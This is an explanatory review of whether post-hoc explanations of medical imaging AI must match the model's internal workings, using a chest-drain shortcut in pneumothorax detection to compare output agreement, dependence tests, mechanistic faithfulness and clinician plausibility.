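# Whether explanations of medical AI must match how the model works

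## What a clinician may want explained

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems in hospitals take in a chest X-ray, a mammogram or a patient's record and return a label, such as "pneumonia", or a probability, such as an 82% chance that a tumour is malignant. Most of the systems that analyse images are neural networks. Developers supply thousands of labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs fit the labels. The finished network contains no list of criteria that a doctor could read.

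Such a system is usually called a black box, because anyone can inspect its inputs and outputs but no one can follow how it gets from one to the other. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) use the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between two kinds of opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot tell by inspection how the training data produced the network's internal numbers. Inference opacity means that they cannot tell why a given input led to a given output. A doctor who wants to know why a film got a particular score encounters inference opacity first, although the answer may lie in the training data.

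Developers often supply an explanation along with a medical model's output. Philosophers, computer scientists and clinicians disagree about whether that explanation must describe what happened inside the model, or may simply fit the model's outputs and give good medical reasons. Some of the disagreement comes from the word "explain", because a doctor may want more than one thing explained.

### The disease, the output and the decision

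In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray, the edge of the lung may then show as a thin line, the pleural line, with only air beyond it. Suppose a model gives an X-ray a high score for pneumothorax, and the screen shows "raised because of the pleural line" under the score.

A doctor may take this as a claim about the patient's disease, that the patient probably has a pneumothorax and the line is the sign of it. A radiologist can check that by looking at the film, whatever the model did. The doctor may also take it as a claim about the model's output, that the number went up because the film contains the line and would have been lower without it. Looking at the film can't settle that; someone has to alter the film and run the model again, or examine the network. Finally, the doctor may take it as a claim about what to do,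 that the line is a good reason to raise the alarm. That depends on the patient's condition and the available treatments. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) lists simple observation among the treatments, along with a chest tube and surgery. So if a patient is breathing easily, a faint line may be a real sign of pneumothorax and may have raised the model's output, yet still not justify a chest tube.

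An explanation of a model's output may not explain the patient's illness. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths among intensive care patients from a large database of hospital records. A visit from a priest was a strong predictor. The visit explains the prediction, but it did not cause the illness, and no doctor would start or stop a treatment because of it. Still, if the hospital changes its visiting arrangements, the predictions may go wrong, so even a doctor who cares only about patients has a reason to want the output explained. Abgrall and colleagues also observe that engineers tend to want the inner workings explained, for instance to find faults, while clinicians tend to want to know whether the output makes clinical sense.

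### The kinds of explanation and how each is made

Most explanations clinicians see are post hoc, meaning a separate method produces them after the model gives its output. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, says this is because many of the tools now in use are black boxes.

The most familiar kind of explanation in radiology is the heatmap, a coloured overlay that is warm where the image mattered most to the output. Heatmaps are often made with Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping), which uses the network's last convolutional layer. This layer holds a rough map of the picture, in which each cell records how strongly certain patterns occur there. Grad-CAM computes how much the score for "pneumothorax" would shift with a small change in each pattern, weights the patterns accordingly, adds them up and stretches the coarse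 result over the image. The heatmap shows only a location, so if the warm patch covers both a pleural line and a tube, the doctor cannot tell from the heatmap which of them raised the score.

Other methods give each input a number. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) cuts an image into patches, hides different combinations of them, records the score each time and fits a simple model to the results. The patches that weigh most in the simple model make up the explanation. LIME needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model, though its results can change with its settings. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit fairly among players. The players here are the features, such as age or blood pressure, and the profit is the model's output. One adds the features in some order, notes how much each changes the expected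 output as it joins, and averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [ v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for feature i, M is the number of features, R runs over the orders, S_R is the set of features before i in R, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known.

The explanation depends on what "known" means, and this choice again raises the difference between explaining a model and explaining a disease. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared two ways of computing v. The interventional method fixes the known features and varies the others as if they were unrelated. For a linear model, each feature's credit is then βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times the distance of the patient's value from the average. The observational method uses the known features to estimate the rest, as one might estimate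 body mass index (BMI) from waist circumference. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. The interventional method gave BMI no credit. The observational method gave it some, because BMI is correlated with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues do not call either method a mistake. In a simulation with gene data from leukaemia patients, the observational method recovered more of the genes that determined the outcome, which is what a biologist would want. But a clinician who sees a bar labelled "BMI" needs to know which method produced it.

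Some systems instead show the doctor a few archived films that most resemble the new one, along with their diagnoses. Usually, a network converts each film into a list of numbers, and the system picks the films whose numbers are closest to those of the new one. Even if all the diagnoses are correct, the doctor may still have to guess how the cases are alike. Two films can have similar numbers because the patients have the same disease, or because they were imaged on the same scanner or both have a tube in place.

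The newest kind of explanation is text. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five small open models by asking whether a film showed a given finding, with instructions to answer yes or no and then explain briefly. For one film with a pneumothorax, the model MedGemma answered yes and added that the lung appeared collapsed, with "a visible pleural line". A language model writes such a reply piece by piece, computing each piece from the image, the question and the words already written, including the "yes". Nothing guarantees that the sentence about the line describes what produced the "yes". Two of the other models, Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision, detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces in the test but wrote about them just as fluently. They described healthy lungs, or named the signs of a collapsed lung and denied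 that they were present. A fluent description of anatomy is therefore poor evidence that a model can detect the disease, and even poorer evidence that it did so using the sign it names.

All these methods start from a model that nobody can read. The alternative is to build a readable one. Abgrall and colleagues give decision trees and linear regression as examples. A doctor can follow the rule from the patient's values to the output, without a separate method to explain it. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, researchers' long-held assumption that readable models are less accurate is increasingly disputed. However, a readable model can still have medically bad reasons for its output, as when a linear regression has a large coefficient for priests' visits.

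### A model that detected the treatment

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. The drain shows up plainly on later films. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examines a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest films from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that the pneumothoraces it missed were very often in patients without a drain. The radiologist then checked the pneumothorax films in the test set and found that 80% of them showed a drain.

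| Pneumothorax films | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.94 | – |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen film with the disease above a randomly chosen film without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that the model flags, measured here at a threshold where it leaves half of the healthy patients unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

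A drain is a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data, but it is a sign that somebody has already diagnosed and treated the disease, not a sign of the disease itself. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put the remaining risk from the pneumothorax in such patients at almost nothing, whereas an untreated one can kill. Hospitals want the software for the untreated patients. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, aimed to move likely cases up the queue of films awaiting a radiologist. At a Munich hospital, Rueckel and colleagues found that a film with a pneumothorax waited an hour and a half on average for its report, although the reading itself took only a minute or two. A patient in the queue whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed has no drain for it. For that patient the relevant figure is 0.77, not the headline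 figure of 0.87, which is higher because four in five of the positive films came from patients with drains, on whose films the network did well.

The gap does not by itself prove that the network used the drains. Small untreated pneumothoraces are faint, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that radiologists commonly miss them too, so a network that did not respond to drains might also do worse on them. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence. Its networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to films with drains even among patients who had no pneumothorax, which the faintness of the disease cannot explain (though patients with drains surely differ from others in other ways too). Training can reduce a network's reliance on drains. Rueckel and colleagues trained a network on films in which annotators had traced the separated pleura. It reached an AUC of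 0.831 on patients without tubes and 0.892 on patients with them. An earlier version, with tracings for under half of its positive films, reached 0.601 and 0.767. The later version was also trained on films from more hospitals, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the tracings alone.

Not every model has this fault. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial system trained on 124 separate findings. Its AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.986 without drains and 0.981 overall. However, the company that sells the system paid for the study, and the test films came from the same population as the training films. Newer designs can still have the problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that learn from films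 together with written reports and found that five did better when a drain was present. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, trained simple classifiers on the internal image data of one of the six, MedCLIP, and found only a small gap, 0.840 against 0.812. They also inspected five films labelled "no drain" and found drains in three, so neither study's result on these data is very exact.

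### Two forms of the question

A model might detect pneumothorax partly by the pleural line and partly by the chest drain. On a film that shows both, it gives a high score with the explanation "raised because of the pleural line". The radiologist sees the line and agrees. The line is a sign of the disease, but the explanation may still be false, since the score might have been just as high with the line painted out. This does not harm the patient, who already has a drain. But after several such explanations, a doctor may conclude that the model is good at finding pleural lines, and so trust a low score for a later patient who has a line but no drain.

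The question of whether the explanation was inadequate even for the first patient has two forms. One is whether an explanation must describe what happened inside the model as it produced the score. The other is whether it is enough for the explanation to fit the model's scores and offer reasons that a good clinician would accept. Whether the clinician finds the explanation believable (its plausibility) and whether it supports the decision (its value as justification) are separate questions, and an explanation can do well on both while misdescribing the model.

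Faithfulness is how well an explanation represents a model, and it has three grades. The weakest is output agreement, where the explanation predicts the same outputs as the model on a stated set of cases. "High when there is a pleural line" might do this where nearly every patient with a visible line also has a drain, even if the model is responding to the drain. Dependence on cited factors is stronger, and requires that changing a factor named in the explanation changes the model's output, so that painting out the line lowers the score. The strongest is match with the mechanism, where the steps in the explanation correspond to steps the model carries out internally, so that some part of the network responds to the line and the score depends on that response.

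## What it means for an explanation to match the model

Researchers can measure each of the three grades of faithfulness. Measuring output agreement requires only a set of cases. Measuring dependence on cited factors also requires altering those cases, and establishing a match with the mechanism requires access to the network's internals.

### Output agreement

An explanation such as "high when there is a pleural line" can serve as a rule that anyone could apply to a film without running the model. Let M(x) be the model's output for case x, E(x) the output that the rule predicts, and D a set of n cases. Output agreement is the share of cases on which the two are equal:

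A(D) = (1/n) Σ 1[E(x) = M(x)]

The sum runs over the cases in D, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose dataset D contains 1,000 chest X-rays. Of these, 100 show a collapsed lung with a pleural line, and 80 of those 100 also show a chest drain. No other film shows a line or a drain. The model flags a film only if it shows a drain, but the displayed explanation is "flagged because of a pleural line". A rule that flags every film with a pleural line would flag 100 films, including the 80 the model flags. The rule and the model therefore differ on 20 films and agree on 98%, even though the explanation gives the wrong reason for every flag the model raised.

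Now the hospital moves the model to its emergency department. Of the next 1,000 patients, 50 have an untreated collapsed lung, and none has a drain. The rule predicts that the model will flag those 50 patients, but it flags no one. The rule and the model still agree on the other 950 patients, or 95%, even though the model misses every collapsed lung.

| | Test films | Emergency patients |
|---|---|---|
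| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pleural line visible | 100 | 50 |
| Drain visible | 80 | 0 |
| Flagged by the model | 80 | 0 |
| Agreement, all cases | 98% | 95% |
| Agreement corrected for chance (κ) | 0.88 | 0 |
| Agreement where there is a line but no drain | 0 of 20 | 0 of 50 |

The patients without the disease account for most of both percentages. Any rule that seldom predicts a flag will agree with any model that seldom raises one. Even the rule "this model never flags anything" would score 92% on the test films. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing A with the agreement that two unrelated raters would reach if they flagged at the same rates:

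κ = (A − A_chance) / (1 − A_chance)

On the test films, A_chance is 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.836, which gives a κ of 0.88. In the emergency department, A_chance is 0.95 and κ is zero. The failure therefore shows up in kappa after the move but not before it, because the line and the drain usually occur together on the test films. It was visible beforehand in the 20 films with a line and no drain, where the rule and the model never agreed. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases went into it. Those cases should resemble the patients the model will be used on, and rival explanations should predict different outputs for enough of them. However, someone would have to suspect already that the model relies on the drain to pick out those 20 films.

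Some explanations are themselves models, called surrogates, trained to imitate the model they explain. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) presents a surrogate for DR-CAML, a neural network with more than six million parameters that reads a hospital discharge summary and gives a probability for each of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes. The surrogate consists of 8,922 linear regressions, one per code, which use the words of the summary but not their order. Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained them on DR-CAML's probabilities, without using the true codes. A reader can look up which words raise or lower the surrogate's prediction for a code.

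Wood-Doughty and colleagues would call the surrogate "perfectly faithful" if its outputs on new summaries were identical to DR-CAML's, a definition that concerns only outputs. How close it came depends on the measure. They turned DR-CAML's probabilities into yes-or-no codes and measured how well the surrogate predicted them, using AUC and F1, for which a perfect score is 1. The AUC was 0.980 averaged over codes and 0.995 with all codes pooled. The F1 score, which combines the share of the surrogate's codes that DR-CAML also assigned with the share of DR-CAML's codes that the surrogate found, was only 0.052 averaged and 0.416 pooled. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on a cut-off, and 0.5 suits the surrogate badly because its outputs are not true probabilities. Still, the AUC of 0.995 would mislead a hospital that wants to know which codes DR-CAML will assign.

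For comparison, the same study trained an ordinary logistic regression on the true codes, with no access to DR-CAML. It predicted DR-CAML's output with a pooled AUC of 0.936, presumably because both models had learned which codes are common. Its AUC averaged over codes was much lower, at 0.734 against the surrogate's 0.980, so the surrogate had learned a good deal about DR-CAML in particular. But the surrogate had not learned DR-CAML's steps, because DR-CAML works on runs of neighbouring words and the surrogate ignores word order. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distrusts post hoc explanations in general. In reply, Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest checking that the two models agree on a given patient before using one to explain the other. This is sensible, but the drain detector would pass the same check on all 80 of its flags.

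### Dependence on cited factors

Let r(x, c) be case x with factor c taken out, and let M now stand for the model's score. The effect of c on that case is

Δ(x, c) = M(x) − M(r(x, c))

If an explanation cites c as the reason for a high score, Δ should be positive and large enough to matter. For the drain detector, painting out the pleural line gives a Δ of zero on every film, while painting out the drain removes every flag. One altered film is enough to show that an explanation doesn't match how the model works, even one that agreed with the model on 98% of cases.

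One can also add a factor. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" for a suspected shortcut c and a label j:

SC(c, j) = P( M(x + c) = j | M(x) ≠ j )

Here M(x) is the label the model gives. The score is the chance that adding c to an input will switch the model's label to j, given that the input lacks c and the model has not already labelled it j. In the example, the model flags all 920 unflagged films when a drain is added to each, so the score is 1. The score for adding a pleural line is 0. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a shortcut if its score for that shortcut was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for all the shortcuts they tried were below 0.1.

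Altering a real X-ray convincingly is harder than writing r(x, c). In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator that adds a finding to a patient's film from a text prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass", and leaves most of the other anatomy alone. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read half of 800 edited films, and they found 93% of the films realistic. Cooke and colleagues then added one finding at a time to films that had been reported as normal, and recorded how the outputs of four existing models changed for the other findings. All four models were affected by findings that should have been irrelevant. For example, adding fluid in the lungs shifted the prediction for hernia. Even in Ark+, the model they judged least affected, adding a lung mass raised the outputs for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles.

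Not all of these changes count against the models. For most prompts, the generator enlarged the heart in 35–50% of the edited films without being asked to, so a higher score for an enlarged heart may have been correct. Cooke and colleagues also warn that the edits may contain traces no human reader can see. The experiment therefore shows that the models depend on the edit as a whole, which can include changes beyond the factor named in the prompt.

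Tests of heatmaps have the same difficulty. A heatmap colours the regions that supposedly mattered most to the model, so one can test it by removing patches from warmest to coolest and measuring the model's confidence. If the map is right, confidence should drop early, leaving a small area under the curve. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran this test on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. When they blacked out the patches, random order gave an area of 0.355, and the heatmap methods that explain a particular diagnosis gave between 0.346 and 0.358, hardly better than random order. When they instead left the patches out of the network's computation, random order gave 0.512 and the two best methods, one of them Grad-CAM, gave 0.336. The first test probably failed to show this difference because the network had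 not been trained on images with black patches, so its confidence collapsed regardless of which patches were blacked out. The ranking of the methods also changed with the way of removing patches. The network was right on only 57% of the test scans, but Poolpol and colleagues reply that an explanation should represent a poor model as faithfully as a good one.

Testing an explanation by removing a factor from the image can mislead even when the alteration is clean. Suppose a different model flags a film if it shows a line or a drain. On a film with both, painting out either one alone leaves the flag in place, so neither seems to matter, although the model responds to both. The test therefore has to include films that show only one of them. If the score drops when the line is painted out, the model depends on the line, but it may depend just as much on the make of the scanner, which the explanation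 leaves out. Dependence on a cited factor therefore does not guarantee output agreement, because an explanation that omits other influences can still predict the model's outputs badly.

### Match with the mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out, from a network's internal numbers, what procedure the network has learned. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation match the steps inside the model.

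A network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, its activations, into the next. Write aᵢ(x) for the model's activations at layer i and sᵢ(x) for those that the explanation predicts. The explanation is explanatorily faithful over a range of inputs D to the extent that

sᵢ(x) ≈ aᵢ(x) for every layer i and every x in D.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that how closely an explanation must match the model depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who only wants to monitor it.

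The words "pleural line" under a score fall far short of this, since they don't identify any activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents something. For the pleural line, the first is that the pattern must carry information about whether a line is present. The second is that removing that information must make the model worse at its task. The third is that copying the pattern into the processing of a healthy film must make the model treat that film as if it had a line. Many studies test only the first condition by training a small classifier on the activations, which can show that the information is there even if the model never uses it.

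The definition assumes that there is something inside the model to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the model's "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it acquired in training, and they argue that it exists and is unique. They adapt Hilary Putnam's argument for believing in scientific theories, which is that the theories' success would be a miracle if they were not roughly true. In their version, networks predict new cases so well that it would be a miracle if their internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world.

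This argument proves less than one would like for medical models. The drain detector also does well on new X-rays from the same wards, because drains accompany collapsed lungs there. Its success is a reason to think it represents something real, but it represents the drain rather than the collapsed lung. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some models memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

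They also assume that people can understand the structure. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and don't argue for it, observing only that their field cannot succeed without it. If a network detects collapsed lungs from a texture that radiologists have no word for, a perfectly faithful explanation of how it does so may be useless at the bedside.

An explanation that matches the model at every step also matches its output, but this is only guaranteed over the same D. If every film in D with a line also has a drain, a pattern the researcher labels "line" may really be a response to the drain, and the researcher couldn't discover the mistake from D. A faithful explanation also doesn't improve the model. A complete and correct account of the drain detector is fully faithful, but the detector still fails to flag the 50 emergency patients.

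### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

An explanation of any grade has to depend on the model it is supposed to explain, and some popular heatmaps fail this requirement. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output layer and working back, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised the shuffled labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the heatmaps could hardly be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

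When Adebayo and colleagues randomised parts of a trained network, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so those methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and a variant that combines it with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed however much of the network was randomised. These maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of the object, much as an edge detector does without any trained model. Other methods had mixed results. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After several blocks of the network had been randomised, its map of one test photograph had scrambled positive and negative values, but the bird in it was still recognisable, so someone judging by eye could have taken the map for a good one.

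Critics of the randomisation test point out that if a picture shows one object on a plain background, almost any map will highlight the object, whether or not the network is trained. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a revised test that uses images with several objects. Some of the methods that failed in 2018, including Guided Backpropagation, pass this version. A survey, *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, accepts randomisation as a quick check but calls it unreliable for ranking methods. The original problem persists, however, in at least one recent method, SplitLRP. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that its maps kept a similarity of about 0.99 after the last three layers of an image classifier were randomised.

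In medical imaging, the test is now a minimum requirement. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* says a heatmap method must at least pass it to count as measuring the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, stresses that a method can pass and still be uninformative.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found a case of this. They trained two networks on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on films from the same hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test on both networks. They then tested whether its maps could be used to separate correct flags from false ones, by measuring how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest. They expected less concentration when the model was wrong.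 At the training hospital, this measure separated correct from false flags with an AUC of 0.484 for one network and 0.524 for the other, which is about chance. The model's confidence reached 0.646 and 0.660. Adding the heatmap measure to a confidence-based warning system tuned at the training hospital never improved its AUC by more than 0.011. For one network it made the warnings worse in Hanoi, because correct flags had more concentrated maps there but slightly less concentrated maps at the training hospital. The study tested only this one summary of a heatmap and involved no radiologists, so a human reader might learn more from the maps than this measure captured.

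The result is more striking because, for one of the two networks, the map is an exact account of part of the mechanism. That network ends by averaging a coarse grid of values and applying a fixed set of weights. If M(u, v) is the full map's value at grid position (u, v), before Grad-CAM discards the negative values, then

Σ M(u, v) = HW (z − b)

where H and W are the height and width of the grid, z is the score and b a constant. The map is simply the score spread out over the image. It therefore matches the network's last step perfectly, and it still gives little sign of an error, because a confident false alarm also comes from strong apparent evidence somewhere in the chest.

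### Searching for an unknown shortcut

Developers often recommend heatmaps for catching a model that is using a shortcut. In the study that introduced the spurious score, Adebayo and colleagues tested this by adding shortcuts to the training data. For instance, they stamped a hospital tag on every hand X-ray in the training set that came from a child before puberty, then trained networks to estimate age group from the X-rays. They did the same with a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the experiments on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

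Someone who knew about the tag and looked at films that had it would see the heatmaps highlight it. On the hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps of a normal network, which did not use the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same films. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude, wrongly, that a normal network relied on it. On films without the tag, the maps of the two networks differed with three of the four methods, but an engineer normally has only one network and can't make that comparison. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

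Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without any explanation and 3 with one. It fell to 2 only among people who were told what shortcuts to look for and had a method that tests named concepts, such as "stripes", one by one. The participants were not clinicians judging X-rays, but there is no obvious reason why clinicians would be better at finding a fault that nobody had described to them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply from the same year, offers a more hopeful view in its subtitle, which states that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on that task.

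A heatmap can only highlight what is in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier whose training pictures of sheep all had a red square in the corner. It misclassified a sheep without the square, and Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. The missing square caused the error, but no heatmap of that picture could show it. Similarly, a heatmap cannot show that an emergency patient's score is low because the patient has no drain, so the search for the cause has to include the training films.

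A heatmap that highlights the wrong place is also hard to interpret. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, trained 11 networks to detect pneumothorax, with AUCs of up to 0.87, and applied five heatmap methods to each. Between 0.9% and 3.3% of the most highlighted pixels fell inside the area that experts had marked. Since that area covers 1.4% of the average image, a random heatmap would have done about as well. Cedro and Chlebus suspect that the networks used cues elsewhere in the image, though they add that a heatmap can easily miss such a small target by a narrow margin. The networks may also have used the marked area while the heatmaps failed to show it, a possibility that overlap scores alone cannot rule out.

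Methods that test concepts have had some success on real medical models. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model, trained on both images and text, that was asked to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the concepts it relied on most was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which is the same kind of shortcut as the drain. Models can also use shortcuts that people cannot see. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), classifiers for Alzheimer's disease have drawn on such cues to patients' sex and race in MRI scans. The researchers found this by comparing heatmaps for the disease with heatmaps for sex and race, so they too had to suspect the shortcuts in advance.

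### Different mechanisms with the same outputs

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, point out that a classifier could tell zebras from salmon by stripes and gills, or by savannah and river. If every zebra in the collection stands on grass, both classifiers give the same answers. If all 100 collapsed lungs in the test films had come with a drain, a line detector and a drain detector would have agreed on every film, and no analysis of those outputs could have told them apart. An altered film could have. The main advantage of testing dependence is that it supplies cases the archive lacks.

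Sometimes even testing networks on altered films cannot show which steps they carry out. Let a be the strength of the pleural line on a film and b the strength of the dark, empty area beyond it. One network computes the larger of the two, max(a, b). Another adds them and subtracts the smaller, a + b − min(a, b). The networks carry out different steps but give every possible film the same score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls such networks functionally equivalent and proposes the axiom that a method for assigning credit to input features must treat them identically. Integrated gradients was designed to satisfy this axiom, so its heatmaps cannot distinguish the two mechanisms. Its designers would not want them to, since they see credit as depending on how inputs relate to outputs.

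If two models give every possible patient the same score, the difference in how they work doesn't matter to a doctor, because no treatment decision can depend on which one the hospital bought. It may matter to an engineer who has to modify one of them. But a hospital can't know that two models always agree. It knows their outputs only for the films it has run, and models that agree on all of those may disagree about the next patient. The practical reason to look for an explanation that matches the mechanism is to find such disagreements in advance. If a researcher finds that the score depends on a part of the network that responds to drains, they can warn the emergency department before the first untreated patient arrives.

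## Agreement with clinical knowledge

A doctor reading films on a ward can compare an explanation with the film and with what they know about the disease, but can't paint out a pleural line and rerun the model, or inspect its activations. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it agrees with what a clinician already believes about the case. For example, "Raised because of the pleural line" is plausible if the film shows a pleural line, but "Raised because of the letters in the corner" isn't plausible for any film.

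Researchers define plausibility in slightly different ways. Rizzo and colleagues compare the explanation with the user's idea of how the model works, so a doctor who already knew that a model responds to drains would find an explanation citing the drain plausible. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, compare it with the known answer, such as the position of a lesion. Most studies of heatmaps do something similar. Radiologists outline the diseased area G, and a program compares it with the highlighted area H, often by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together:

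IoU = |H ∩ G| / |H ∪ G|

This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they don't overlap at all. Computing it takes much less effort than asking a doctor to assess every heatmap.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation is faithful, as the term is used here, if the model's output depends on the factor the explanation cites. An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. The table gives an example of each combination, using the drain detector and a line detector, whose score depends on the pleural line.

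| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Line detector: "raised because of the pleural line" | Drain detector: "raised because of the pleural line" |
| Implausible | Drain detector: "raised because of the chest drain" | Line detector: "raised because of the letters in the corner" |

The most dangerous of these cases is a model that relies on drains but whose explanation cites the pleural line, because the doctor has no reason to object. Rizzo and colleagues warn that such explanations may deceive users about how a model behaves. When a model relies on the pleural line but its explanation cites the letters in the corner of the image, the harm is different, since the doctor may reject a sound score. An explanation that correctly cites the drain helps the hospital, because any radiologist knows that a drain is a treatment and can work out that the model will miss patients who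 haven't had one.

Real networks may have faults that an explanation of this kind would expose. Many newer networks cut an image into patches and contain "attention heads", each of which computes how much information to take from each patch. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a head that, on one chest X-ray, gave 35% of its attention to a single corner patch with "D CLINO" printed on it, 68 times an even share, and almost none to the lungs. The head favoured the corner in 123 of 200 films. No radiologist would accept printed letters as a sign of disease. However, attention only shows where a head takes information from, not whether the letters affect the output.

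An implausible explanation may mean that the model is flawed, or that it has found a real sign doctors have overlooked. The explanation alone can't show which. Testing the model on patients without the cited factor can help distinguish the two, as it did when the AUC for pneumothorax fell to 0.77 on X-rays without chest drains.

### Approval as a score

Researchers often grade explanation methods by plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023; "XAI" means explainable AI) cites a review of papers that introduced new methods. Of the 181 papers that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria. The 2023 paper argues that researchers should stop grading methods this way.

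The paper argues that a panel of radiologists can reasonably supply the correct diagnosis for a patient, but can't judge whether an explanation is right about the model, because they can't see what the model did. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022), an earlier study by the same group, concludes that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness at all. A radiologist's approval of a heatmap shows only that the heatmap agrees with the radiologist's own judgement.

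The 2023 paper also argues, in terms of probability, that for a given explanation, knowing how plausible people find it tells you nothing more about how faithful it is. This seems too strong. It would be true if what the model learned were unrelated to what clinicians know. But a model trained on radiologists' diagnoses may well have learned some of the signs that radiologists use, and a plausible explanation of such a model is more likely to be faithful. However, whether the model learned those signs is usually in doubt, as it was with the drains, and a doctor's approval of the explanation can't settle that.

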